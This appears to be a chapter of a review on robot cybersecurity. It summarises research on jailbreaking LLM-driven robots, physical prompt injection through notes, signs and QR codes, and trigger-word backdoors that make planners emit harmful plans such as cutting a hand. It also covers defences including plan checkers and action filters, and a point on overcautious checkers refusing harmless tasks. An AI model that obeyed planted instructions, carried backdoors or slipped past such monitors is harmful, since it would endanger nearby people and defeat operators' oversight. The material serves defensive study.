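Jailbreaks of robots first attracted wide attention in 2024. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, a program called RoboPAIR subverted all three systems it was tried on. The researchers had the full code of one, a driving model called Dolphins, and part of the code of another, the Jackal robot. With the third, the Unitree Go2 robot dog, they could only send prompts and read the replies, so keeping the code secret did not protect it.

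A jailbreak can also give an attacker access to the rest of the robot. In a talk abstract published by the Chaos Computer Club, Qu, Xu and Xiao report that they jailbroke the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid with one spoken or typed sentence, then took full control of the robot's computer. Better refusals might have prevented the jailbreak, and a restricted account for the agent would have limited the damage if they failed.

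### Notes and signs

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a printed note could redirect a planner. The team photographed a robot's worktable, which held plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and one of 20 misleading notes. A model received the photograph with an order to put a fruit in the blue basket, and replied with an item, a basket and a list of steps. The team tried every note, plus a harmless greeting, with three table layouts and three wordings of the order, and ran each combination ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials.

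The misleading notes succeeded in 29.4% of trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 27.0% with GPT-4o, but in only 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. These averages depend heavily on the choice of notes. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written to look like orders from an operator, the system or a safety authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the wording.

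Gemini's failure rate rose to 41.2% when the order stated the whole sorting rule, apparently because a note could then replace that rule with a different one.

The models also had to explain their plans, and their explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and obeyed it in 76.7% of those, or 27% of all trials. Qwen mentioned it in 24.2% of trials and obeyed it in 20.7% of those. A monitor that searched the explanations for mentions of the note could have flagged nearly every successful attack, along with many harmless cases in which the model ignored the note.

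No robot arm moved in the experiment, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse. Samarakoon and colleagues repeated each situation ten times but set the models to give the most predictable answers, so the repeats are closer to copies than to independent tests. The 1,800 results for each model therefore rest on 180 different situations.

Attacks that use signs can also work on moving machines. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for the most effective wording and colours, and their signs succeeded at least 87% of the time on a real robotic vehicle. They also simulated a drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one strewn with debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it chose the other roof in 92% of runs when a sign there said it was safe.

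### The robot dog at Black Hat

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 showed planted instructions working on a physical Go2. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team used only the robot's built-in camera and microphone, with the Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models, and did not break into the controller, steal a login or change the firmware. Phrases spoken nearby could make the robot behave more aggressively. In another demonstration, the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump.

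The article's headline describes the robot attacking a person, which is more than the text supports. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible on a commercially available robot, but the article gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliable the attack is.

BT6 describes three kinds of failure. The robot may move in ways that break its task or safety rules, take commands from the attacker's context instead of the operator, or ignore, delay or reinterpret what the operator says next. The third is particularly dangerous if the operator stops the robot by telling the model to stop, so a stop command should bypass the model and preferably go to independent safety hardware.

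The team also found a skill named "attack_people" in the Go2's firmware, and a command that switches off obstacle avoidance. Designers should give a model only the skills its job requires, because it can't misuse an action it has no access to. For example, a model that guides visitors around a museum doesn't need to control obstacle avoidance.

### Backdoors planted in training

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in planners for household robots in *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference. Many robots send their tasks to a large language model on a central server. A developer can adapt this model to kitchen work without changing it by training a "soft prompt", a small set of numbers that accompanies each request. The attacker tampers with the soft prompt, either by supplying its training data or by getting into the training process, and never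 touches the robot or the central model.

The planner then behaves normally until a particular nonsense word appears in the task. At that point it writes a harmful plan, such as finding a knife, picking it up and cutting someone's hand.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models with two trigger words each, and attack success ranged from 97.3% to 100%. Attack success is the average share of the harmful steps that appeared in the plan, so a plan that includes finding a knife but no cutting still earns partial credit. Partial credit had little effect on these results, because with three harmful steps, an average of 97.3% means that at least 92% of the plans contained all three.

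An owner would have little chance of noticing the backdoor. When the task contained no trigger, at least 99.4% of plans were free of the harmful steps. In a household simulator, all five models tested had a slightly higher average success rate on ordinary tasks with the backdoor than without it.

The choice of trigger words also affects how well a backdoor stays hidden. When the team planted ten triggers picked by hand, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, so a tester who typed a few odd words would probably have found it. With triggers selected by an optimisation program, the figure fell to 2.5%.

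The team also had a real robot arm carry out one of the plans with a toy knife and a toy hand. They did not run a series of physical trials, so the high success rates apply only to written plans. The attacker also has to get the trigger word into the robot's task. The models were small, mostly with 6 to 8 billion parameters.

*AttackVLA* (2025) tested backdoored VLA models on a real Franka arm over 200 trials. The models carried out the attacker's chosen sequence, such as throwing a piece of fried chicken into the rubbish, 50% of the time, and completed 60% of their normal tasks. Making an arm finish a long movement is harder than making a planner write three lines, whether the task is malicious or normal.

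### Vetting models and data

A robot maker should know where every part of its AI model came from, including the training data and any small add-on such as a soft prompt. The robot should check signatures on these files, as it does for firmware. Signature checks won't catch data poisoned before signing, so the maker also has to inspect the data and control who can run the training.

Testing a finished model is less reliable. MuTRAP's planners would have passed a test of ordinary household tasks. Al Nahian and colleagues note that existing scanners mostly look for a single trigger with an unusually strong effect. They expect many independent triggers to weaken that signal, and they leave defences against their own attack to future work. Retraining a suspect model on clean data may not remove a backdoor, since *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) presents a VLA backdoor designed to persist through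 later fine-tuning.

It is often easier to keep a backdoor's trigger from reaching the model. If a delivery robot accepts only room numbers and items from a menu, nobody can put a nonsense trigger word into its task. This restriction rules out free conversation with the robot, which is the main reason some products use a language model. It also doesn't stop a backdoor triggered by an object in the camera image.

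### Separating instructions from observations

The obvious defence against planted notes is to make the model take orders only from the operator and treat everything it sees as information. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple ways to do this: warning the model in its instructions to ignore any orders in the scene, asking the same model in a separate call whether the plan matched the original order, and covering all writing in the photograph before the model saw it. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack still worked.

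| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning to ignore written orders | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all writing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning worked almost perfectly on Gemini, but when the order included the sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time. A manufacturer that changes the AI model in its robot therefore has to test the defence again.

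None of the defences made the robot worse at sorting fruit when the note was harmless. That is weak evidence that they do little harm to performance in general, because sorting fruit never requires reading. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that can't see writing may be useless for finding a warehouse shelf or checking a medicine label. Covering the writing also depends on software that finds it, and an attacker might use a symbol or a QR code that the software doesn't recognise as text.

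Ordinary code can sometimes do better. The order named the blue basket, so a short program could have compared that with the basket in the plan and rejected any mismatch. A note on the table can't change that comparison. But this check works only if the order is specific enough, and an order to tidy the kitchen gives the program nothing to compare.

Burbano and colleagues doubt that filtering text or authenticating instructions can work outside closed settings. A household robot can have a list of people it obeys, but a self-driving vehicle has to respond to a sign held by a road worker it has never seen and cannot authenticate. They argue that the robot must instead judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and mission. That is surely the right aim, but it leaves the decision to the same kind of model that the sign misled. A safer, more limited rule would let a stranger's sign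 slow or stop the vehicle but not override the vehicle's own detection of an obstacle.

### Checking the plan

A plan checker looks for harmful steps in the planner's list, whether they came from a jailbreak, a note or a backdoor. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with MuTRAP, used a separate language model as the judge.

Some harmful plans are hard to spot because no single step looks dangerous. In one example from PROTEA, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated steps in between. To catch such plans, PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks the plan one step at a time, tracking where each object is and what it contains.

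To test the judge, Altaweel and colleagues inserted 91 harmful behaviours into 750 ordinary household plans. They measured recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision, the share of flagged plans that were harmful. When the judge read the whole plan at once, precision was at least 0.90 for all six language models tested. Recall ranged from 0.955 for Grok-3-mini to 0.507 for Phi-4, which missed almost half the harmful plans.

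PROTEA's step-by-step method greatly improved recall for the three weakest judges. For the other three it mostly added false alarms:

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.807 | 0.940 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.754 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.689 | 0.955 | 0.946 |

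These judges assessed one step at a time and flagged harmless actions such as walking towards a rubbish bin, turning on a second light or throwing away clean towels.

A checker's precision depends on how many harmful plans are in the test, so it does not directly give the share of legitimate tasks the checker blocks. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless plans, Grok-3-mini's scores would mean blocking about 7 harmless plans when it read each plan whole, and about 43 when it went step by step. Nearly every plan in a real home is harmless, so even at the lower rate the robot would wrongly refuse about one task in 14, and its owner would probably soon turn the checker off.

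Step-by-step checking is also slow because each safe step needs one call to judge it and another to update the record, so a 20-step plan could take 40 calls. A robot can wait that long before it starts cleaning a room, but not while it is catching a falling glass.

These results don't show that PROTEA would stop MuTRAP. Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves instead of using plans from a backdoored planner. Their six categories of harm include fire, poisoning and injured animals, but not a robot cutting somebody. They used a real robot only to demonstrate the danger, by having it throw away a container of medicine. They also assume that the judge is trustworthy and has an accurate description of the room. If the judge receives the same false sensor data as the planner, it may approve a harmful plan.

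### Why refusals in words are not enough

Makers of language models train them to refuse requests that sound harmful. Feng and colleagues point out that text-based safeguards don't verify whether a movement respects the robot's physical limits or suits its surroundings. For example, "Move the tray one metre to the left" sounds harmless, even if the tray holds hot soup and a child is standing on the left. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) cites an attack called Blindfold that uses innocent language to request an unsafe physical action.

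A robot can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a harmless request. "Cut it into small pieces" sounds violent out of context but is a normal request in a kitchen. A robot that judged requests by their wording alone would refuse some useful work and still accept the order about the tray.

Feng and colleagues therefore want robots to check both the meaning of each proposed action and whether it satisfies physical constraints. An action filter does the physical check between the planner and the motors, blocking or altering commands that would break a physical limit. Because it checks movements rather than words, it can also restrain a VLA model, which produces no written plan.

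### A worked action filter

One way to build an action filter is with a control barrier function, a formula for how much safety margin remains. Let *d* be the distance in metres between a robot and the nearest person, and suppose that the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres away. The barrier function is *d* − 0.5. The filter lets this margin shrink only in proportion to its size, here at a rate of 2 per second, so the approach speed *v* in metres per second must satisfy:

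*v* ≤ 2(*d* − 0.5)

At a distance of 0.8 metres, the margin is 0.3 metres and the limit is 0.6 metres per second. If the AI model proposes 1.0 metre per second, the filter cuts it to 0.6. At 0.5 metres the limit is zero. A robot that starts at 0.8 metres and always moves as fast as the filter allows will have about 4 centimetres of margin left after one second, and will keep slowing down without coming closer than 0.5 metres. The filter applies the same limit whether the proposal came from a jailbreak, a planted note or a mistake by the model.

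The guarantee holds only if the robot can follow the formula. To follow it from one metre away, where the limit is 1.0 metre per second, the robot has to brake at 2 metres per second squared. If it can brake only half as hard with a full load, the engineer has to lower the rate to 1 per second, and the robot must start slowing at 1.5 metres. If a person 0.8 metres away walks towards the robot at 0.4 metres per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second. If they walk faster than 0.6 metres per second, it has to back away.

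The filter also hinders some legitimate tasks. A robot that must stay half a metre from everyone can't easily hand someone a cup. The designer can add a handover mode with a shorter minimum distance and a very low speed, but a person should have to start it, because a planted note might otherwise cause the model to switch it on.

An action filter also doesn't account for what the robot is handling, so it would let a robot pour bleach into a coffee cup as long as the arm moved slowly and kept its distance from people. A plan checker might catch the bleach but miss an arm moving too fast, so a robot that does varied work around people needs both.

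### When the distance is wrong

If the person is still 0.8 metres away but the sensor reports 2.0 metres, the filter calculates a limit of 2 × (2.0 − 0.5), or 3.0 metres per second, and allows the proposed 1.0 metres per second unchanged. The robot uses up its real margin in 0.3 seconds and reaches the person half a second later if nothing else stops it. The false reading causes this even though the filter's code is correct and nobody has tampered with it.

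An action filter relies on accurate sensor readings. Interference with a LiDAR, altered sensor firmware or a dirty lens could all produce a false reading. The filter can reject some false readings by itself because they imply impossible movement. If the measured distance to a person jumps from 0.8 to 2.0 metres in a hundredth of a second, the person would have to be moving at 120 metres per second. An attacker who shifts the reading gradually would get past this check.

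A second sensor of a different type gives better protection. If the filter always uses the shorter of the two distances, an attacker has to falsify both to make the robot go too fast, but only one to make it stop. AuthGuard-R describes a similar weakness in language models, where false but plausible warnings can keep a robot standing still. The risk of unnecessary stops is usually worth accepting for a slow wheeled robot in an open corridor. For a drone or a robot on a staircase, the designer first has to make sure that it can stop safely.

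## Other layered models and the dispute over them

The five-layer model has no layer for a robot's AI model or its cloud service. Other research groups have divided robots differently, and some of their schemes include these parts. But the robot-security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches doubts that anyone yet knows enough about attacks on humanoids to build such schemes.

### Four ways to divide a robot

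The oldest of the other schemes is a manual for security testers, *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018). It divides a robot into physical, network, firmware and application layers and lists 34 checks under them, each with an objective, a reason and a method. For firmware updates, a tester checks whether the maker signs them and whether the robot verifies the signature before installation. The manual also calls for a robot's internal network to be as well protected as its external one. The MiR-100 transport robot illustrates the risk of a poorly protected internal network, since outsiders could reach its safety computer over Wi-Fi.

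Some of the 34 checks suit an office computer better than a robot. One checks that an account locks after at most five wrong passwords, but a lockout could shut out an operator in an emergency. Another checks that the robot stops operating as soon as someone disables a critical component, but stopping could make a walking robot fall.

Surve and colleagues (2025) divide humanoids into seven layers: physical, sensing and perception, data processing, middleware, decision-making, application, and social interface. They adapted the idea from the OSI model, a standard seven-layer description of computer networks. The data processing layer includes the fast control loops that keep a robot balanced.

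Feng and colleagues (2026) divide all embodied AI, including self-driving cars, into four layers: (1) physical interaction, (2) system and middleware, (3) algorithm and decision, and (4) cloud–edge and data. In their model, device drivers and buses connect the first two layers, middleware topics connect the second and third, and remote interfaces and updates connect the third and fourth.

| | Five layers (2022) | Robot Security Framework (2018) | Seven layers (2025) | Four layers (2026) |
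|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sensors belong to the physical host | Physical, as components | Sensing and perception | Sensors in physical interaction, interpretation of their data in algorithm and decision |
| AI model | No layer | No layer | Decision-making | Algorithm and decision |
| Cloud | No layer | Application, mainly as a control centre | No separate layer; updates and remote interfaces are in application | Cloud–edge and data |
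| People | Human-robot interface | No separate layer; accounts and privacy are in application | Social interface | No separate layer; physical contact is in physical interaction |

No scheme has a separate layer for each of the four. Feng and colleagues' scheme has the best place for a cloud service but no obvious one for an operator's login, while Surve and colleagues' scheme has the reverse problem. A maker that already uses the five layers can add the missing rows more easily than switch to another scheme. Feng and colleagues describe their architecture as "not universally superior".

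### From 530 papers to a percentage

To build their model, Surve and colleagues searched four databases for research published from 2015 to 2025. They found 530 papers, read 150 in full and kept 89. From these they drew 39 attacks and 35 defences and assigned each to a layer. They argue that the attacks fall into seven groups because humanoids have seven parts, not because researchers happened to study those parts.

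Their own tables weaken that argument because they place some of the same work in more than one layer. A study of falsified satellite positioning appears under both data processing and decision-making, and printed patches that hide people from a camera appear under both sensing and social interface. Quarta and colleagues' experiment on the ABB arm supports entries in the physical and application layers. A better test would be to ask a second team to group the attacks without seeing the seven layers. Many of the studies also concern cars, drones or voice assistants, so their relevance to humanoids has to be inferred. That inference is often reasonable, since a LiDAR works much the same way on a car as on a robot.

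Surve and colleagues then developed a score called RISK-MAP. Each attack gets a weight *w*, its likelihood multiplied by its impact, or zero if it doesn't apply to the robot. For each defence, the assessor rates how well it can stop the attack and how fully the maker has implemented it. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and their product is the defence's effective coverage, *e*. The combined coverage of an attack, *c*, is:

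*c* = 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*₃₅)

The robot's score is the weighted average over all attacks:

score = 100 × (sum of *w* × *c*) ÷ (sum of *w*)

Suppose two defences work against an attack. The first has a rating of 0.75 but the maker has half implemented it, so *e* is 0.375. The second has a rating of 0.5 and the maker has fully implemented it, so *e* is 0.5. Together they cover 1 − 0.625 × 0.5, or about 69%. If this attack has a weight of 0.48, and the robot's defences cover 20% of a second attack with a weight of 0.08, the robot scores about 62%.

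Multiplying in this way assumes that defences fail independently, and it favours robots with many weak defences. Ten fully implemented defences that each stop a quarter of attempts have a calculated combined coverage of 94%, but if all ten stop the same quarter, the true coverage is 25%.

Digit, a humanoid for moving goods, scored 79.5%. The Unitree G1 EDU scored 48.9%, and Pepper, a social robot, scored 39.9%. To check how much these results depended on its estimates, the team recalculated the scores 1,000 times in a Monte Carlo simulation, randomly changing the inputs by up to 25%. The resulting margins were only 3 to 4 percentage points.

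The narrow margins don't rule out a consistent error in the ratings. Random errors mostly cancel out across ratings of 1,365 pairs of attack and defence, but if the assessors were too willing to believe makers' documents, all 1,000 runs would share the mistake. Every run also used the same formula, which assumes independence, so the margins don't test that assumption either.

Surve and colleagues worked from datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, without testing the robots. The score therefore measures how well a robot's documented defences match a weighted list of published attacks, not the probability that the robot will resist an attack. It can't account for unpublished flaws or for documented defences that don't work in practice. The likelihoods are especially uncertain because the team knew of no major public attack on a humanoid.

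They warn against using the score to rank very different robots, since a simple robot may score well merely because it lacks a vulnerable part. They recommend it mainly for finding weak points in a single robot. For this they also give each layer a score from 0 to 5, which measures how much that layer's defences help against all attacks, not how well the layer itself is protected. The G1 EDU could therefore score highest in the application layer and still be vulnerable to unauthorised use of its programming interfaces, an attack on that layer.

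### Taking a robot apart instead

In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (September 2025), Mayoral-Vilches asks how anyone can "systematize knowledge that barely exists". Most of the 89 studies concern isolated weaknesses, such as a misled LiDAR, rather than the takeover of a commercial robot. Mayoral-Vilches points out that security researchers learned a great deal from real attacks, including Stuxnet, which changed how engineers protect industrial control systems. On this view, frameworks supply useful vocabulary, but researchers need to test them by examining actual robots.

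Mayoral-Vilches was also the lead author of the 2018 framework. The two positions are compatible, because the 2018 framework gives checks to perform on a robot, whereas RISK-MAP turns documents into a number. The objection is much stronger against the number than against the checks. It has also weakened somewhat since 2025, as researchers have published many more robot flaws, although published flaws are not the same as attacks.

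For the 2025 study, Mayoral-Vilches took apart a Unitree G1, examined its files and recorded its network traffic. The settings for the robot's internal services had two layers of encryption. The outer layer used the same static key in every G1, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could remove that layer on all of them. The inner layer depended on details of each robot's hardware. Mayoral-Vilches decrypted only the outer layer, although the abstract says that static keys allow offline decryption of the settings. The robot also ran a version of ROS 2 that had been unsupported since May 2023.

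The G1 sent data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice, no request for consent and no way to opt out. The published sample of this data includes battery readings, joint positions and temperatures, the robot's tilt, running services and memory use, but no sound or pictures.

The abstract nevertheless says that the robot transmits audio, visual and spatial data. The G1 does carry such data internally and has software that can send video to the cloud. But in a shorter paper on the same robot, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm this kind of surveillance from their limited inspection of the telemetry.

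The study gives good evidence of undisclosed telemetry, but it does not show that the robot was sending recordings of people. The robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second, which is far too little for ordinary video. The study also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, but at that rate the total would have been about 77 million bytes. Two or three condition reports of about 4,600 bytes each would account for less than a tenth of even the smaller total, which leaves most of the traffic unexplained.

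After analysing the service encryption, Mayoral-Vilches gives the G1 an "Overall Security Rating" of B+ and calls its weaknesses minor. The study's conclusion lowers the rating to B, and neither grade is defined. A table lists the robot as having no hardcoded secrets, despite the static key, and compares it with an "industry average" without giving the data behind it. The shorter paper calls the G1's security architecture the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot, but also describes the Bluetooth set-up flaw that gave attackers complete control of the G1. For a buyer, the B+ is therefore best read as praise for the design of the service encryption rather than a judgement on the whole robot.

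### Three verdicts on one maker

The B+ for the G1 does not necessarily conflict with the 48.9% for the G1 EDU. The percentage comes from RISK-MAP, which covers everything from hardware to social interaction, while the B+ rests mainly on encryption and service management. One assessment relied on documents and the other on a single robot with particular software. Because of these differences, neither result can be converted into the other.

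A third assessment, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, looks even worse, giving Unitree's four-legged robots an average of 2.2 out of 10 across encryption, authentication, firmware, known flaws and trust in the supply chain. The method deducts points for published flaws, which disadvantages makers whose robots researchers can easily buy. How Unitree compares with Ghost Robotics depends on the weights. Ghost Robotics also gets 2.2 when all five categories count equally, but its very poor authentication lowers its score to 1.4 when the weights favour safety.

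The individual findings are more useful than the totals. RISK-MAP identified tampering with running software as a weakness of the G1 EDU, and Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 had no runtime attestation to detect it. In this case, a review of documents pointed to a real gap. But RISK-MAP's 39 attacks don't include a maker collecting data without telling the owner, so it could not have covered the telemetry.

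Mayoral-Vilches overstates the case in saying that theoretical frameworks could not have anticipated the flaws in the G1. In 2018, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues had already told testers to look for hardcoded credentials, data collection that users don't know about and outdated middleware, and the 2025 study found close equivalents of all three. A checklist can suggest where to look, but testers still have to examine the robot to find out whether it has the flaws.

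Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes the AI agent CAI. In the G1 study, CAI ran on the robot, mapped Unitree's cloud service and prepared attacks without carrying them out. The study concludes that only AI systems of this kind can defend against attackers who use such systems. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it didn't compare CAI with any other defence. Some of the weaknesses CAI found can be fixed by ordinary means, such as restricting access to a file that holds a private key.

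This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the recommendation. It matters less for the finding of a shared key, which other researchers can check on their own robots. Huang and colleagues, at two universities, independently found a similar problem in Unitree's Go2.

### When layers fail together

The usual case for layered controls is that an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose a robot has three layers and each stops 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, each lets through a tenth of the attacks that reach it, so only 0.1% pass all three. Now suppose that one key opens all three layers and that attackers steal it in 10% of attacks. Whoever passes the first layer also passes the others, so 10% get through, a hundred times as many.

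Many robots probably fall between these extremes. If each of three layers stops 90% of attacks overall, attackers have the shared key in 2% of attacks, and the layers fail independently in the rest, about 2.1% of attacks get through. Adding a fourth layer that accepts the same key would lower this only to 2.0%. Giving each of the three layers its own key could lower it to 0.1% or less. Even 0.1% may be too high if an attacker can automate the attempts, since 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

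The Go2 came close to the worst case. Unitree used the same built-in key in every robot to protect Bluetooth pairing and the Wi-Fi password. Its cloud service relied on the pairing process when registering an owner and did not require the robot to prove its identity with a secret of its own. Someone with the key could therefore defeat the protection of pairing, the Wi-Fi password and cloud registration, and could register an unclaimed robot as their own. Huang and colleagues call such weaknesses "fundamentally cross-layer".

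Keys can also leak before the robot is switched on. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites a 2025 demonstration in which an altered copy of SROS2 secretly sent the keys it created to an attacker, who could then impersonate the robot's programs.

Layers also fail when an attacker can bypass them. The Go2's voice assistant refused inappropriate requests in English but accepted equivalent ones in Chinese. Better training could fix that, but not the robot's factory-set password, which let anyone on the same network control the robot's computer without speaking to the assistant.

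The G1's service encryption shows how separate layers can help. The static key opened the outer layer, but the inner layer held because it depended on the individual robot's hardware. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues believe a determined search could break the inner layer too.

### One attack across several layers

Feng and colleagues trace three attacks through their architecture, one starting at a sensor, one in the middleware and one in the training data. The training-data attack passes through the most kinds of control. Suppose the target is a warehouse arm run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model:

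1. An attacker slips a few false demonstrations into the maker's training data. A check on who supplied them might stop the attack here.
2. The maker trains the model, which learns a hidden response to a particular object. The model passes ordinary tests because the object doesn't appear in them.
3. The maker signs the model and sends it out as an update. The arm verifies the signature, which is genuine.
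4. Months later the object comes into view. The camera is working properly, and its images are authentic.
5. The model orders a fast swing towards a worker. The middleware delivers the command because the model has permission to move the arm.
6. An action filter calculates that the arm would come too close to the worker and blocks the movement.

The signature check, the camera's authentication and the middleware's permissions all work as intended, but none of them stops the attack. A maker that assessed each layer separately could reasonably conclude that all were well protected and still miss it.

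Organising controls around such attack paths would expose the problem, but a maker can't list every path. Seven layers allow 42 one-way connections between them and 210 two-step paths through three different layers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* sorts attacks by type instead. This includes some attacks that a list of parts would miss, such as making an operator in a headset feel sick so that they steer badly. But a list of attack types would also miss any new type.

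Surve and colleagues tried to narrow the choice by calculating which two-step paths carry the most risk. The highest risk they report for Digit is on a path from data processing through decision-making to application, even though they consider decision-making Digit's strongest area. They also tested three-step paths, which didn't change which paths were most dangerous. Their formula almost guarantees that result because it multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so an extra step can never raise a path's risk and usually lowers it. Real attackers may still need long paths, as in the Bluetooth takeover of the G1 EDU, which depended on several controls failing in turn.

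Controls are best placed at the connections between parts, where a check can stop false or dangerous information before the next part acts on it. Haskard and colleagues recommend this, as do Surve and colleagues, though their models use different layers. The layers are still useful for deciding which team is responsible for each part. Attack paths are most useful for testing, and a maker could begin with a few that end in injury or affect the whole fleet.

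The maker should also record what each control depends on, including its keys, computer, sensors and suppliers. A record for the Go2 would have listed the same key for Bluetooth pairing, Wi-Fi set-up and cloud ownership, so Unitree could have seen that stealing that key would defeat all three.

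## Applying the model to a hospital delivery robot

The five-layer model is easier to judge on one machine than in general, so this section applies it to Carrier, an invented robot that takes medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. Many of Carrier's risks come from the real case of Aethon's TUG, a delivery robot that hundreds of hospitals were using when the security company Cynerio published five flaws in it in 2022.

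### The TUG flaws of 2022

TUG robots carry medicines and supplies, open doors by radio and take lifts without help. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes a central server that exchanged commands with the robots, the lift panels and the staff's computers.

Cynerio found the robot flaws by chance. In late 2021, one of its researchers was working on an installation at a customer's hospital and noticed odd network traffic that seemed to involve the lift and door sensors. The traffic led to the TUG server, which showed hospital maps and pictures from the robots' cameras without requiring proper authorisation. The researchers then found they could also control the robots.

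CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists five flaws caused by missing controls. Two were failures of authorisation that let an outsider create an administrator account or read the staff's hashed passwords without logging in. A third left the robots' command channel open to anyone who could reach it. The last two let an attacker plant code in the management web pages, where it would run in the browser of whoever opened them. According to Cynerio, the underlying mistake was that the server relied on security checks in the user's browser, where an attacker could bypass them, and did not repeat them itself.

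Aethon fixed the flaws with version 24 of the server software and checked that firewalls were active at every site. Some hospitals also needed new firmware and an operating system update. The hospital where Cynerio discovered the flaws had not connected its robots to the internet, but Cynerio found several others that had. CISA knew of no public exploit for the flaws.

Cynerio sells security products for hospital devices, so it benefits when such flaws look alarming. Its researchers considered most of the worst outcomes too dangerous to test, so they inferred them from the functions they could access. Aethon fixed the flaws, which confirms that they existed.

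### Carrier's assets and interfaces

Carrier is a wheeled robot with locked drawers and a top speed of 1.2 metres per second. A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls its one arm, which lifts sealed packages onto a ward's shelf. The robot's programs communicate through ROS 2. A separate safety controller, with its own laser scanner and signing key, stops the wheels and arm when someone comes too close. The hospital has 12 of these robots, and the maker manages them through a cloud service.

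An assessment starts with what the hospital could lose:

- **People's safety.** Carrier can hit someone, block an exit or deliver the wrong medicine.
- **The medicines**, some of which are worth stealing.
- **Access to restricted areas**, because doors and lifts obey the robot.
- **Private information**, including camera images and records of who receives which medicine.
- **The delivery service**, which the wards depend on every day.

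The assessor then lists every route by which information or a person can reach these assets. Carrier has ward tablets, badge readers, a Wi-Fi connection, a cloud link, software updates, service ports, and a camera that captures whatever people put in front of it. It also exchanges messages with the door and lift controllers. The assessor could easily leave out these links because another company supplies the controllers, but the TUG investigation began with this kind of connection.

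### Rating five threats

The assessment of Carrier follows the method of Yaacoub and colleagues, but they rate 18 of their 20 attacks as having a high or very high likelihood, which gives a hospital little idea of where to start. Carrier's assessors therefore score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores, and add a question about injury. All the numbers in the assessment are illustrative.

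| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Possible injury | Score with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger controls the fleet through the cloud service | 4 | 5 | 20 | Collision | 10 |
| An extortionist stops every robot | 4 | 4 | 16 | Late medicine | 6 |
| Someone steals medicines with another person's badge | 4 | 3 | 12 | Missed dose | 6 |
| Altered firmware disables the safety controller | 2 | 5 | 10 | Collision | 5 |
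| A planted sign misdirects the arm | 2 | 4 | 8 | Blow from the arm, or wrong medicine | 4 |

By the same method, a fleet takeover is critical for confidentiality, integrity, availability and authentication alike, while the extortionist mainly affects availability.

The takeover gets a 4 for likelihood because several makers have left out the same authorisation check, and AI tools now help attackers find such mistakes quickly. The sign gets a 2 because the attacker has to visit the ward and has little to gain. McKeon's trade press article *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerabilities Impact Mobile Robot Used in Healthcare* makes a similar point about the TUG, arguing that most attackers want money and have no incentive to harm patients or disrupt hospitals. That is a good reason to rate a deliberate collision as less likely than theft, but extortionists do have an incentive to disrupt hospitals, because a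 hospital that can't deliver medicines is under pressure to pay.

The scores are judgements, and a small change in one can reorder the threats. CISA gave the TUG's open command channel 9.8 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 8.1, according to GCVE's *CVE-2022-1070* (2022). Both scores reflect the same level of harm, but CISA's is higher because the agency rated the attack as easy, while the database lists it as hard. If Carrier's assessors also considered the attack hard and lowered the likelihood of a takeover from 4 to 3, the takeover's score would fall to 15, just below the extortion threat.

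Multiplying likelihood by impact also understates rare but severe threats. Altered safety firmware scores lower than theft, although it could kill someone. Carrier's maker therefore also requires a control for every threat with an impact of 5, whatever its score.

### Controls, owners and tests

The grid below has a row for each of the five layers, plus one for the AI model and one for the cloud service. The person named in a row's "govern" column owns every control in that row.

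| Layer | Govern | Protect | Detect | Respond |
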